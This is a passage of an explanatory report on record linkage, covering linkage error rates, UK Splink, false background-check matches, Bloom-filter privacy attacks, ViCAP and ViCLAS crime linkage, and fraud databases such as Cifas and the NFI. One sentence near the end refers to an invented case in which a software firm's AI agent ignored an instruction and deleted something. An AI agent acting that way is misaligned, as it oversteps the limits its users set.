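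Both identifiers help only if somebody has taken a sample. Lenders and benefit offices do not fingerprint their customers, and the police usually take no print of the suspect when a complaint does not lead to an arrest. The agencies must also connect their systems. Harris County and the Texas prisons both base their ID numbers on fingerprints, but they issue different numbers and have no table for converting one into the other. Gross and Mueller-Smith therefore had to treat the two files separately, although many people were in both.

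### How often linkage goes wrong

Linkage error is hard to measure because usually nobody knows which records truly belong together. Gross and Mueller-Smith could measure it in the Texas files because the fingerprint numbers showed which records belonged to the same person. They ran several matching methods on names, birth dates and in some cases sex and ethnicity, withholding the fingerprint numbers, and then checked the results against those numbers. Random forests, which combine the votes of many small decision trees, performed best.

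| Method | Links that were correct | True matches found |
|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement on five of six parts of the name and birth date | 93% | 76% |
| Match weights, with allowance for similar spellings | 90% | 72% |
| Random forest trained on 5,000 pairs that people had labelled | 95% | 77% |
| Random forest trained on 5,000 pairs labelled by fingerprint | 91% | 84% |
| Random forest trained on 1 million pairs labelled by fingerprint | 93% | 89% |

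The exact rule missed about a quarter of the true matches, and match weights did slightly worse on both measures. A more flexible version of the weights found 81% of matches, but only 88% of its links were correct. This is a poor result for the Fellegi-Sunter approach, but the files had no addresses, which left little information to compare. The best random forest was trained on a million labelled pairs, which few agencies could obtain. Even so, 43,508 of its 608,055 links were false, which is about one link in 14 but only one for every 46 million possible pairs.

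Three research assistants judged each of 5,000 pairs of records. By majority vote, they found 92% of the true matches, and only 4% of the matches they declared were wrong. However, the pairs were a random sample, and most were obviously records of different people. The clerks in a two-threshold system see only the doubtful cases, where they would probably make more mistakes. The assistants also paid too much attention to names and too little to birth dates. A random forest trained on their labels found fewer matches than one trained on fingerprints.

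The exact rule found 79% of true matches for men but 68% for women, who change their surnames more often. The best random forest narrowed the gap, finding 90% for men and 88% for women.

Gross and Mueller-Smith also tried their model on 330,756 people who were in prison in nine other states on 1 July 2017. Nobody can be in two prisons on the same day, so all 2,001 links the model made had to be false. This method counts false links without knowing the correct matches, but it cannot count missed ones. *False Discovery estimation in Record Linkage* (2025) offers another way to count false links, which is to mix invented records with the real ones and count how often the software links the invented ones to somebody. The paper notes that no measure of linkage error works for every kind of data.

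The UK Ministry of Justice has no fingerprints to check its matches against. Its free software, Splink, uses Fellegi-Sunter weights and expectation-maximisation. The ministry built it after finding that existing packages could not handle tens or hundreds of millions of records. It rejected exact rules because they missed too many links and became hard to manage in large numbers. The ministry's *Splink Master Record* lists 27 million records from the criminal courts, prisons and probation, and nearly 39 million more from the family and civil courts. The software compares names, birth dates, current and past addresses, and sentence dates. To find duplicates within the prison records, it can also use birthplace, height and weight.

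The Ministry of Justice first used Splink mainly for research. Its *Data First (Splink)* describes datasets that academics can use after training and approval. Each dataset comes with links at a high, medium and low threshold, so researchers most worried about false links can choose the strictest. Splink now also supports daily work. Court staff use it to find a defendant's probation records, sometimes by choosing from a list of possible matches. In a pilot in Essex, it finds the police numbers of people on probation so that the police can report any new arrests. Another pilot, the Core Person Record, aims to give each person one identifier across the criminal courts, prisons and probation. *Splink* (Bond, 2026) describes how the ministry adapted the software to update links almost as soon as the source records change.

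None of these accounts gives an error rate. The ministry has staff label sample pairs and check cases near the threshold, but it says their labels cannot count as the truth because different people label the same pairs differently. The UK Statistics Authority's *EAP190 Quality of admin data linkage* (2023) says more generally that clerical review is less accurate on administrative records than on census and survey data, so analysts cannot identify errors with confidence. The Ministry of Justice's later account of the weekly runs (2026) explains how staff save the results of each stage to help them trace faults, but not how they evaluate accuracy.

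In November 2025 a member of Parliament asked whether Splink could reduce the number of prisoners released by mistake. Richards (2025), in *Prisoners' Release*, answered for the ministry that early testing of the Core Person Record had shown that staff got more accurate and timely information, but that the ministry had not yet evaluated the effect on mistaken releases. Splink may well improve on the earlier mix of rules and manual searches, but the published evidence does not show by how much, or how many people have someone else's record attached to theirs.

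### A false match in a background check

In 2012 a Rent-A-Center store offered Richard Williams of Chiefland, Florida, a job, subject to a background check. He had no criminal record, but the screening company, later part of First Advantage, matched his name and birth date to a man known as Ricky Williams, who had a conviction for selling cocaine. Ricky Williams lived about 300 miles away and was four inches taller. Richard disputed the report and won, but the store had already hired someone else.

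The same mistake happened a year later, when a Winn-Dixie supermarket offered Richard a job and First Advantage reported that he had committed burglary and aggravated battery on a pregnant woman. These were other crimes by Ricky Williams. The state website that the company used to verify the records showed that Ricky was in jail in another county. Richard again had the report corrected and again lost the job, but Winn-Dixie hired him about five months later.

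The company's rule for common names might have prevented this. Staff had to match a third identifier or get a supervisor's approval, and they did neither for the first report. The rule made sense because agreement on a common surname has a lower match weight. With the numbers used earlier, agreement on surname and birth date alone gives odds of about 18 to 1. If one person in 200 has the surname, u rises to 0.005 and the odds fall to 3.6 to 1. A difference of four inches in height would have reduced the odds much further.

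After the first dispute, First Advantage blocked the cocaine record from appearing in Richard's reports again. It did not record that Richard and Ricky were different people, so Ricky's other convictions could still appear. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Florida's *Order Denying Motion for Judgment as a Matter of Law* points out that, without that information on file, the mismatches could continue for as long as Ricky committed crimes.

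First Advantage argued that it was right 99.62% of the time. It had produced 3,554,163 reports containing public records between 2010 and 2013, and had corrected 13,392 of them because a record belonged to someone else. The judge replied that the relevant accuracy rate was the one for people with common names, which was probably much lower. The count of corrections also leaves out anyone who never disputed a false match, perhaps because an employer turned them down and they applied elsewhere.

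The jury awarded Williams $250,000 in compensation and $3.3 million in punitive damages. In 2020 an appeals court upheld the finding that the company had wilfully broken the law but reduced the punitive damages to $1 million, according to Justia's *Williams v. First Advantage Background Services Corp* (2020).

The same screening business, then called LexisNexis, had similarly matched a delivery driver, David Alan Smith, to a fraud conviction belonging to David Oscar Smith. The error delayed the driver's hiring by six weeks. The company had asked the employer for a middle name but did not require one. An appeals court held that a jury could reasonably find this negligent, though not wilful, as Justia's *Smith v. LexisNexis Screening Sols., Inc* (2016) reports.

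### Linking records without sharing names

Privacy-preserving record linkage lets organisations search for people they have in common by comparing encoded details instead of sharing their full records. Eight lenders who each lost £300 to the same woman, for example, might be willing to compare their losses but not their customer lists.

In the simplest version, keyed hashing, the lenders agree on a secret key. Each lender uses it to turn a customer's name and birth date into a string of characters that reveals nothing by itself. The same details always produce the same string, so a third party without the key can find identical strings and tell the lenders which records match. If the lenders used no key, anyone could encode every common name with each of the roughly 36,500 birth dates in a century and compare the results with the lenders' strings to identify customers.

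Keyed hashing finds only exact matches. Changing one letter of a name produces a completely different hash, so a person who alters their name slightly for each lender would go undetected. Accidental errors also prevent matches, and *Secure Privacy Preserving Record Linkage of Large Databases* (Schnell and Borgs, 2017) reports error rates of up to 20% per identifier. If three identifiers each agreed for 80% of true matches, independently of one another, about half of the true matches would disagree on at least one identifier.

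Bloom filters allow for small differences between names. A Bloom filter is a row of zeros and ones that represents a name. Software splits the name into overlapping pairs of letters, uses keyed hash functions to choose a few positions in the row for each pair, and sets those positions to one. "Petersen" and "Pedersen" have seven letter pairs each and share five, so most of the ones in their rows are in the same places. The third party can measure this similarity without seeing either name. Christen, Ranbaduge and colleagues (2018), in *Precise and Fast Cryptanalysis for Bloom Filter Based Privacy-Preserving Record Linkage*, call the technique popular for this reason.

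The same property leaks information. If the lenders encode surnames separately, the most common row in a British file probably stands for Smith. An attacker with a public list of surname frequencies can guess several common names this way, work out which positions belong to which letter pairs, and use those to decode rarer names. Niedermeyer, Steinmetzer and colleagues (2014) broke the basic version in *Cryptanalysis of Basic Bloom Filters Used for Privacy Preserving Record Linkage*, and Christen and colleagues later published another attack. Attackers can also map which encoded records resemble one another and compare the map with one made from a known population.

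One defence is to flip some of the ones and zeros at random. It draws on differential privacy, a mathematical way of limiting what data reveal about any one person. Ziyad, Christen and colleagues (2026) state their objection in the subtitle of *The use of differential privacy for privacy-preserving record linkage*: "Protecting the bits but ...". Flipping also makes true matches look less alike, so stronger privacy tends to cause more missed links.

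Even if nobody breaks the code, it hides only the details that go into it. Each lender still learns from a match that its customer borrowed from another lender. That is the purpose of the exercise, but the customer may have had a right to keep it private. Encoding also makes human review harder, because a clerk cannot see from two rows of ones and zeros that one man is four inches taller than the other. For borderline pairs, the lenders would have to reveal the original details to a reviewer or let the software decide alone.

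## Linking crimes by behaviour

When police have no fingerprint, DNA profile or name to match, they can still compare how offenders committed their crimes. Police often lack such evidence. *The FBI built a database that can catch rapists*, a 2015 investigation by the American news organisation ProPublica, reports that police collect DNA in only about half of rape cases.

In the late 1950s Pierce Brooks, a Los Angeles detective, investigated the murders of two models. In both cases the killer had tied up the body with rope in a way that suggested practice. Brooks spent a year reading out-of-town newspapers in a library, until he found a report on Harvey Glatman, who had been arrested while trying to kidnap a woman with rope. Brooks connected the cases, and a court sentenced Glatman to death. Brooks later lobbied Congress to pay for a computer that could do this kind of search, and in 1985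 he became the first manager of the FBI's Violent Criminal Apprehension Program, or ViCAP.

### How ViCAP and ViCLAS work

ViCAP collects murders that look random or sexual, sexual assaults by strangers, suspicious disappearances, and unidentified bodies of probable murder victims. A local investigator fills in a form about the crime, the victim and the offender's behaviour. The first version had 189 questions on paper, and FBI staff typed the answers into the computer. Investigators now answer nearly 100 questions online. An FBI analyst then checks that the entry is complete and eligible. Software compares the case with others in the database, scores the attributes they share and ranks the possible matches. Analysts also run searches, and they send any promising links to the police agencies concerned, which have to investigate them. This description comes mainly from the Department of Justice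 Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation’s Violent Criminal Apprehension Program* (2024). The audit dates the matching software to 2010, although ViCAP officials told ProPublica in 2015 that continuous comparison of new cases was still only a plan.

The Royal Canadian Mounted Police studied ViCAP and then built its own version in the 1990s, the Violent Crime Linkage Analysis System (ViCLAS). Several European countries now use it too. The ViCLAS booklet has 38 pages and 156 questions, according to Bennell, Snook and colleagues in *Computerized Crime Linkage Systems* (2012). Trained analysts link the crimes. In the usual routine, described in *How Analysts Use AI in High-Stakes Crime Linkage* (2026), an analyst reads about the new crime, lists behaviours that the offender may repeat, searches for other crimes with those behaviours, and reads the results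 closely to decide which ones the same offender could have committed. In Canada, a panel reviews each suggested link before the local police receive it.

Analysts look for two kinds of behaviour. An offender's modus operandi is what he does to complete the crime and get away, such as wearing gloves or giving a false name. His "signature" is what he does beyond that to satisfy some psychological need.

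Bennell and colleagues argue that crime linkage systems rest on four assumptions: that different people code the same crime in the same way, that the data they enter are accurate, that serial offenders behave consistently and differently enough from other offenders to be told apart, and that analysts can find these patterns. They found no compelling evidence for any of the four.

### Whether people code crimes reliably and accurately

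In a study reviewed by Bennell and colleagues, Martineau and Corey gave 237 police officers a two-page summary of either a murder or a sexual assault and asked them to complete a ViCLAS booklet. The officers' answers agreed 79% of the time for the murder and 88% for the assault, but most of this agreement was about things that had not happened. Suppose a form lists ten weapons, and one officer ticks the gun while another ticks the knife. Both leave the other eight boxes blank, so they agree on 80% of the boxes even though they disagree about the weapon.

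Occurrence agreement avoids this problem by counting only the boxes that at least one officer ticked. It is zero in the weapon example. Martineau and Corey's officers had an occurrence agreement of 38% for the murder and 25% for the assault. Snook and colleagues later gave ten Canadian investigators a full case file instead of a summary, and average occurrence agreement across 106 items was 31%. Only 11 items reached 80%, the level researchers usually require, and agreement about weapons was 2%.

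These officers knew they were coding for a study, so they may have taken less care than they would over a real case, but they also had fewer distractions. Specialist units avoid part of the problem by not having investigators fill in the form. In the UK, detectives send their case papers to the Serious Crime Analysis Section, where analysts who have usually trained for several months enter the data under supervision. Staff check each entry against the police file before anyone analyses the case.

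Some evidence suggests that trained people do better. In *Linking serial sexual offences* (Woodhams, Tonkin and colleagues, 2019), two experienced researchers coded the same 20 South African cases. The study measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 when two people agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. For the 70 behaviours that at least one researcher had recorded, kappa ranged from 0.74 to 1. This is far better than the officers managed, but the set of cases was small, both coders co-wrote the study, and it did not test the analysts who code for the police every day.

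Even when coders agree, their entries may be wrong, because two people can copy the same mistake from a file. Bennell and colleagues knew of no study that had checked linkage data against what happened. They suggested testing coders on solved cases, as hospitals do with medical records. ViCAP has its analysts check every entry by hand, but by October 2023 more than 18,600 cases were waiting for review. The analysts had reviewed 3,225 in the previous year, so clearing the queue at that rate would take nearly six years even if no new cases arrived.

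### Whether offenders are consistent and distinctive

Violent offenders' behaviour, like other people's, depends on the situation as well as on their character. A rapist who usually tries to seem friendly may become violent if a victim resists. Bennell and colleagues cite a study of 75 Swedish sex offenders that compared each man's earlier offence with his first reoffence. Agreement between the two offences (kappa) ranged from 0.22 to 0.34 for features such as death threats, penetration and injury. Choice of victim was more stable, at 0.79 for attacking males and 0.49 for attacking strangers. Bennell and colleagues found case histories of signatures but no published research that tested whether signatures help to link crimes.

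Later studies had more favourable results. Woodhams and colleagues collected 3,364 sexual offences from police units in five countries, with 166 yes-or-no items on each. They paired the crimes within each country and measured how alike each pair was by dividing the number of behaviours present in both crimes by the number present in at least one. The median similarity was 0.44 for pairs by the same offender and 0.24 for pairs by different offenders.

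This is the same calculation as occurrence agreement, applied to two crimes instead of two officers. The Canadian officers' forms about the same crime scored 0.25 to 0.38, lower than specialists' records of two different crimes by the same man. The two studies used different questions, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that careless coding could hide most of the consistency in offenders' behaviour.

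Woodhams and colleagues used a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve to measure how well similarity separates the two groups. The curve plots the rate of hits (correct links) against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold for declaring a link. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen pair of crimes by the same offender scores higher than a randomly chosen pair by different offenders. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

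The AUC for the full data was 0.85. It ranged from 0.76 to 0.85 in four of the countries but was only 0.56 in Finland, which is not clearly better than chance. This may be because the Finnish records covered only 42 of the 166 items. Pakkanen and colleagues (2017) compared several statistical methods on the same 3,364 crimes and reached an AUC of 0.91 with the best, a Bayesian method. *Enhancing Binary Encoded Crime Linkage Analysis Using Siamese Network* (2025) presents a prototype that uses a pair of identical neural networks, which learn to place records close together if they belong together. The paper calls the evidence for consistency and distinctiveness "extensive".

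That is fair if the claim is that crimes by one offender are usually more alike than crimes by different offenders. Whether they are alike enough to find in a large database is a much harder test. Woodhams and colleagues showed this by choosing a threshold with a false alarm rate of about 15%:

| | Classed as linked | Classed as unlinked |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs by the same offender | 3,247 | 1,322 |
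| Pairs by different offenders | 532,170 | 2,869,509 |

The method found 71% of the true links, but only about one in 165 of the pairs it linked was correct. Passing the threshold adds about 2.2 points of match weight, compared with about 4 for the blood group that misled the Yorkshire Ripper detectives.

The British database held about 30,000 cases, so comparing one new crime with all of them at this threshold would produce about 4,500 false alarms. A stricter threshold would reduce that number but miss more true links. In practice, analysts first filter cases by place, date or the offender's ethnicity, and can exclude solved cases if the offender's DNA does not match. Behaviour can then help to rank the short list that remains, but it is usually weak evidence by itself.

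Most tests probably also overstate how well the method works, because they use only solved series. Tonkin, Woodhams and colleagues (2016) point out that such samples do not reflect how police use linkage in practice. Police may have solved a series because the offender kept doing the same unusual thing, and the method is most likely to succeed on such series. The crimes of an offender who varies his behaviour may be in separate unsolved files, so researchers cannot include them in a test as a known series.

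Woodhams and colleagues partly addressed this problem by including 92 unsolved crimes that DNA had linked. The AUC for these crimes was 0.79, compared with 0.86 for solved series, which is a meaningful drop but still much better than chance. However, this sample includes only offenders who left DNA at more than one scene, so it provides no evidence about how consistently more careful offenders behave.

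### Whether analysts can find the links

Bennell and colleagues found no study of how accurately trained linkage analysts work. The closest evidence came from detectives, students and members of the public:

- Canter and colleagues gave 32 British detectives descriptions of 12 sexual attacks by four men. There were 12 correct links to find. The most common score was three, and the best was eight.
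- Santtila and colleagues asked people to link 30 vehicle crimes by ten offenders. Investigators did better than people with no police experience, but specialists in vehicle crime did no better than other investigators.
- Bennell and others tested students and police professionals on 38 pairs of burglaries. The students did better than the police, and a simple statistical model generally did better than both.

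In the burglary study, participants relied too much on details of the break-in that were poor evidence of a shared offender. Telling them that crimes close together are more likely to have the same offender made them more accurate. The tasks were artificial, and trained analysts have more information and time. Still, police experience alone did not make people good at linking crimes.

*Linkage Behaviours and Outcomes for Serial Sexual Offenders* (Batinic, 2022) examined 78 links that ViCLAS analysts in Ontario had suggested between 57 known offenders and other crimes. Investigators had confirmed four of them (5%) and rejected nine (12%). Another 63 (81%) were still unresolved, one was awaiting an extension, and one had no recorded outcome.

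The low number of confirmed links does not mean the analysts were usually wrong. In more than half of the unresolved cases, the inquiry had stopped for a reason related to the victim. Often she no longer wanted to take part, and sometimes she had moved away or could not remember details. Some files had little physical evidence, and some offences were decades old. For 16% of the unresolved links, the police gave no explanation.

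The analysts combined behaviour with other evidence. They used a description of the offender in 95% of the links, the location in 94%, his sexual behaviour in 94% and how he approached the victim in 83%. Combining the two makes the method more useful in practice than one would expect from the AUC figures, but it also makes it impossible to tell from the Ontario results how much the behavioural items contributed.

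Egger had hoped that ViCAP would overcome linkage blindness by getting agencies to talk to each other. In Ontario, both investigators worked for the same agency in 72% of the suggested links. According to the reports, the investigators had contacted each other in only 23% of cases, and this share was the same whether they worked for the same agency or different ones.

### Why ViCAP has linked so few crimes

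ProPublica found that about 1,400 of roughly 18,000 American police agencies took part in ViCAP. In 2013 they entered 240 sexual assaults and 232 homicides, in a year when the FBI recorded 79,770 rapes and 14,196 murders. The FBI did not publish how many crimes ViCAP had helped solve. A review in the 1990s found 33 linked crimes in 12 years.

Low participation is especially damaging because two crimes can be linked only if both are in the database. If agencies entered one crime in 200 at random, the chance that two crimes by the same man were both there would be one in 40,000, and halving coverage would remove three-quarters of the links that could be found. The true odds are better than one in 40,000, since many rapes and murders do not meet ViCAP's criteria and police are more likely to enter those that look serial.

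ViCAP has helped solve some crimes. In 2007 a truck driver, Adam Leroy Lane, attacked a girl in her bedroom in Massachusetts, and her parents overpowered him. ViCAP analysts noticed that the attack resembled a murder in a stalled New Jersey investigation. New Jersey detectives questioned Lane and he confessed. The lead detective told ProPublica that the case might never have been solved without ViCAP. This was one of three successes that the FBI offered to ProPublica, so it doesn't show how often ViCAP succeeds.

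The length of the ViCAP form cannot be the main reason for the low participation, although police complained about it and entering a case could take an hour. The FBI roughly halved the original questionnaire in the 1990s and also put terminals in large police departments. Submissions then rose to about 1,500 a year by 1997, but fell to 463 in the 2018 financial year. ViCLAS asks more questions than ViCAP, yet it had more than 500,000 cases by 2015, when ViCAP had 89,000.

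Requiring police to submit cases made much more difference. Ontario and Quebec required police to use ViCLAS by 2012, and ProPublica reported in 2015 that all Canadian police agencies were filing reports. In the United States, Texas and Georgia passed similar laws, and the Justice Department made ViCAP entries a condition of grants for testing old sexual assault evidence. Submissions rose to 13,750 in 2023, about 30 times the 2018 figure. Participation stayed low elsewhere, and only 9% of agencies had registered by October 2023. The police departments of New York, Los Angeles and Chicago together entered 63 cases from 2017 to 2020, while reporting more than 31,000 murders and rapes.

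Entering more cases has not yet produced many more known links. In *ViCAP Usage and Viability for Sexual Assault Investigations*, Benson-Goldsmith, Campbell and colleagues (2024) surveyed programmes whose grants required them to use ViCAP. Twenty-four of 64 gave usable answers. The programmes that entered cases had submitted about 150 each on average, but only two programmes reported a match. One respondent wrote that most of its cases had "nothing unusual about them". Another thought that older cases were unlikely to match because other agencies had not entered theirs.

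The FBI also did not give ViCAP the staff to handle the extra cases. ViCAP had about ten positions throughout the increase, and in the 11 months to September 2023 it delayed or refused 101 of 232 eligible requests for analysis. In 2015, ViCLAS had more than a hundred staff and a reported budget of $14–15 million a year, while ViCAP had 12 staff and about $800,000. The Canadian police credit ViCLAS with linking about 7,000 unsolved crimes since 1995, but this is their own count, and not all the links led to an arrest.

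ViCAP therefore stayed small largely because submitting cases is voluntary, and its recent growth has achieved so little partly because it is understaffed. Even a complete database would probably be limited by the weakness of behavioural evidence. The Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General found that the FBI has no meaningful measure of ViCAP's results, so nobody can say how large that limit is. Everyone the auditors interviewed about ViCAP's analysis reports praised them, but the auditors reached the recipients of only nine reports.

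### What carries over to other databases

Any database that links events by written descriptions needs people to describe the same event in the same way. In the invented example, one software firm called its agent's deletion "permissions misconfigured" and the other called it "agent ignored instruction". Giving both firms the same form would help only if they ticked the same boxes. Designers can test this with little effort before launch by giving several people the same file and calculating occurrence agreement for each question. They can then rewrite or drop the questions with low agreement. Central coders may be more consistent, but their number has to grow with the number of reports.

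British ViCLAS analysts told the researcher Davies that the way an offender first approaches a victim is particularly useful for linking crimes, because he chooses it before the victim can react. Designers of other databases could similarly favour questions about details that depend least on the circumstances of one event.

A high AUC on a small test set is weak evidence that a linking tool will be useful. Its developers should also estimate how many false links a user would have to read for each true one in a database of realistic size. Their test set should include repeats that were linked by independent evidence, as the unsolved crimes were by DNA. If they use only repeats that people noticed because the reports looked alike, the tool will seem better than it is.

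Finally, the people who suggest links need to find out whether they were right. British analysts complained to Davies that they were seldom told. ViCAP used to ask for feedback on its reports but stopped, partly because leads could take so long to produce results. Batinic could study outcomes in Ontario only because the province requires investigators to respond. A database should record unresolved links separately from confirmed and rejected ones, because how they are counted can greatly change the measured accuracy. The Ontario analysts' accuracy would be 86% if all the unresolved links were correct and 5% if all were wrong.

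## What makes organisations contribute to a shared database

Even a perfect matching method cannot link records that organisations keep to themselves, so coverage, the fraction of relevant events that reach a shared database, limits how many repeat failures it can detect.

How much coverage a database needs depends on its use. Suppose a nurse harms patients at five hospitals, and each hospital has a 50% chance of filing a record. An analyst looking for a pattern needs at least two records, and has an 81% chance of getting them. A sixth hospital checking the nurse's job application needs only one, and has a 97% chance of finding it. If each hospital has only a 20% chance of filing, the figures fall to 26% and 67%. These figures assume that the hospitals decide independently. But whatever stops one hospital from filing probably affects the others too, so the risk that nobody files is higher.

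Filing a report takes work, may lead to a lawsuit and mostly helps others. To encourage filing, some databases let only contributors search, while others rely on legal requirements to report or protection from lawsuits. A few just offer a useful tool and rely on people choosing to use it.

### Cifas: filing in exchange for searching

Cifas, a British not-for-profit, runs a database in which banks, insurers and other firms record frauds against them. Cifas' *National Fraud Database Principles* require members to file their own cases to benefit from everyone else's. Members filed more than 421,000 cases in 2024. A lender that checks applicants against the database has good reason to remain a member, so it keeps filing even though each case mainly protects its competitors.

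To file a report, Cifas members need more than suspicion. They must have reasonable grounds to believe that someone committed or attempted fraud or another financial crime, and their evidence must be "clear, relevant and rigorous". The conduct must fit one of Cifas's case types, and the firm must normally have refused or withdrawn the product because of the fraud. Mondaq's *Cifas markers and how to challenge them* adds that the firm must be able to report the conduct to the police with confidence.

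Once a case meets the standard, the member must file a record of everyone involved. But the standard also excludes real frauds that nobody investigated, like the eight £300 loans.

When a member finds a fraud marker against an applicant, it decides how much weight to give the marker based on the product and how much risk it is willing to take. Cifas' *Information for consumers* tells people that they can ask a firm why it refused them and which fraud-prevention agencies it used. The database also lists victims of identity fraud, to protect them from further misuse of their details, and members must clearly distinguish them from suspects.

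A Cifas marker against a suspected fraudster normally stays on file for six years. Some people discover it only when they cannot open a bank account or a lender rejects their mortgage application. To dispute it, they must first complain to the firm that filed it, and Cifas will not initially remove the marker unless that firm agrees. If the firm refuses, they can go to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which settles disputes between customers and financial firms. The ombudsman can review the firm's actions but not those of Cifas, according to its *Fraud markers*.

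Many disputes involve people whose accounts received stolen money. In its published decisions, the ombudsman expects a bank to have strong evidence that the customer knew the payment was, or might be, illegitimate. Proof that the money arrived is not enough, because a fraudster may have tricked the customer into passing it on. The ombudsman has told banks to remove markers when they could not show that the customer knew. As at First Advantage, the number of successful complaints is lower than the number of errors.

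*Confronting the 'Fraud Bottleneck'* (Button et al., 2015) examined how organisations impose their own sanctions on fraudsters, and what this means for justice. A Cifas marker can work like such a sanction, making ordinary banking difficult for years without a court hearing the case. The data protection regulator provides some outside supervision. According to Cifas' *National Fraud Database legitimate interests assessment*, the regulator can inspect Cifas' arrangements with public authorities, and audited Cifas in 2014.

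### The National Fraud Initiative: sending data by law

Every two years, public bodies send Britain's National Fraud Initiative (NFI) whole files of employees, pensioners, tenants and benefit claimants. Software compares the files for contradictions, such as a pension still being paid to someone recorded as dead, so the NFI does not depend on anyone noticing a fraud. Each body then gets a list of its own matches to investigate. According to the Public Sector Fraud Authority's *National Fraud Initiative Report 2022–2024*, more than 1,100 organisations supply data. Many have to do so by law, while others volunteer.

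Sending whole files makes it hard to hide an embarrassing case, because the sender usually doesn't know which records are problems. In one round, the departments had nothing to report until software compared their payrolls. The environment department then discovered that one of its employees was also being paid for a full-time job at the health department. He had held three government jobs over two periods, and two security clearances at once, by leaving his civil service history out of his applications.

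Requiring bodies to contribute seems to have achieved high coverage among those covered by the requirement. *The National Fraud Initiative in Scotland 2026* (Audit Scotland, 2026) reports that 127 bodies had to take part in the latest round and that their auditors checked whether they did. The auditors found fundamental problems with data submission at only two bodies, down from five in the previous round.

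The savings are harder to judge. The scheme claimed £477.5 million for England in the two years to March 2024, but only £73.0 million of this was fraud and error that it had actually detected. The other £404.4 million was an estimate, mostly of losses that would have happened later. These are the largest categories:

| Category | Detected | Estimated | How the estimate works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions | £11.7m | £167.8m | Annual pension times the years until the dead person would have turned 85 |
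| Checks for private firms | None | £137.8m | Fixed sums, such as £12,000 per insurance application or claim declined |
| Council tax discount for people living alone | £20.4m | £31.5m | Annual discount times two |
| Housing benefit | £24.3m | £5.4m | Weekly reduction times 19 |
| Disabled parking permits | None | £26.8m | £675 per permit cancelled |

Pensions and private firms account for three-quarters of the estimate. Suppose a man with a pension of £5,225 a year dies at 70, and the scheme finds out a month later. The scheme has detected an overpayment of about £435, but it adds an estimated saving of £78,375, as though nobody would otherwise have noticed his death for 15 years. Some families conceal deaths for that long, but many would have told the scheme within weeks.

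The insurance formula applies when a firm declines somebody whose address it cannot verify. As written, it would count a £12,000 saving even if the firm had declined an honest customer who had just moved house.

Even the detected amount compares well with the scheme's income of £3.2 million, although that figure excludes the time councils spend on investigations. By March 2024 public bodies were recovering £67.4 million of the £73.0 million. However, the National Audit Office's *Using data analytics to tackle fraud and error* (2025) estimates that fraud and error cost British taxpayers £55–81 billion in 2023–24. The NFI's claimed savings for the whole UK, estimates included, were about £255 million a year, less than half of 1% of that cost, though much of the cost involves money the scheme doesn't check.

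The share of matches that prove useful varies widely. The London borough of Barnet investigated 340 people who appeared to be receiving both housing benefit and student finance, and all 340 had failed to declare income. Cheshire West and Chester Council received 456 matches from a pilot comparing council tax records with death records. It cleared 428, found 16 errors and two frauds, and had ten still to settle, so about one match in 25 was useful. Most of the £70,659 it identified probably came from one house, whose owner had died in 2015.

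The authority tells public bodies not to assume fraud until they have investigated a match. This limits the harm from false links, although some councils suspend payments while they wait for an answer. It also means the results depend on how much time staff have to investigate. Nation.Cymru's *Fraud checks uncover £8.7m in incorrect payments and potential savings in Wales* (2026) reports that the latest Welsh total was the highest of the last five rounds, but that auditors warned slow investigations could leave public money at risk.

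Another law can block a compulsory scheme. The NFI used to match social care records in England and Wales, but stopped after a 2016 amendment put those records in the same legal category as patient data. The authority calls this "wholly unintended" and has been seeking a change in the law.

Voluntary participation has had mixed results. One large public pension scheme chose to join and produced £93.7 million of the claimed pension savings, more than half the total. It had a direct financial reason to join, since every death it learns about saves it money. Audit Scotland, however, could not recruit enough housing associations for a voluntary pilot. Letting private firms such as insurers and car hire companies search the shared data had raised the claimed savings, but it worried the housing associations and put them off joining. The Scottish Government considered compelling them but decided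 that the case for changing the law was too weak.

### Pandemic unemployment fraud: an optional hub

In the United States, each state runs its own unemployment insurance under federal rules. Congress expanded the benefits in 2020, and states paid out about $888 billion in pandemic-related claims. Every claim included a Social Security number, so by comparing their files, states should easily have been able to see when somebody used the same number in several states.

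The states' association already ran the Integrity Data Hub, which could compare claims across states, and in May 2020 the US Labor Department "strongly recommended" it. But states did not have to join, and those that did could choose which data to send. The department's inspector general later found that between March and October 2020 states had paid $29 billion to claimants whose numbers appeared in more than one state. The U.S. Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *COVID-19* (2025) examined what had gone wrong.

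By September 2023, 51 of the 53 state and territorial agencies were using the hub to some degree, but many sent only initial claims and left out the continued claims that people file to keep receiving benefits. Three of the ten agencies that the auditors examined closely did not successfully run the check for claims in several states. These were the agencies of California, Texas and Florida, three of the largest states. Texas had trouble exchanging data with the hub, while the other two had not adopted the check. A consulting firm hired by the Labor Department pointed out that when large states hold back data, the others lose much of the benefit of taking part.

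The inspector general's analysis was better at finding potentially improper claims than the hub was. The inspector general's office had collected data from states nationwide, partly by subpoena, while the hub could not compare claims it had not received. The two efforts also used different methods, so coverage may not explain the whole difference.

The owner of a number that appears in two states may be innocent, because a thief may have used the number or a state may have good reason to find the claim legitimate. The auditors tested 181 of the flagged claimants, who had received $1.6 million. States confirmed 25% of this money ($404,288) as fraud. Only $53,824 of the confirmed fraud went to people who had themselves filed in several states, and the rest involved identity theft and other schemes. The 25% cannot be applied to the full $29 billion, because the inspector general had picked claimants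 from agencies with high payments per person and the auditors did not check whether the states' decisions were right.

Nobody knows how often the hub's warnings were correct either. It flagged claims 1.2 million times during those months, and the Labor Department judged it by how many claims it received and flagged. States did not have to report whether a flagged claim turned out to be fraudulent. The inspector general recommended requiring this in 2022, but the department had not done so by June 2025.

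A federal order has since increased the use of another central tool, Do Not Pay, which lets agencies check recipients against records such as death lists before paying them. After President Trump ordered stronger payment checks in March 2025, the share of federal programmes with access rose from about 4% to 99% in a year, according to the US Treasury's *Treasury Expands Do Not Pay to 99% of Federal Programs* (2026). The Treasury screened 2.3 billion records in the 2026 financial year, up from 641 million. These figures do not measure how many payments agencies stopped, or how many of those were legitimate.

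### The National Practitioner Data Bank and Charles Cullen

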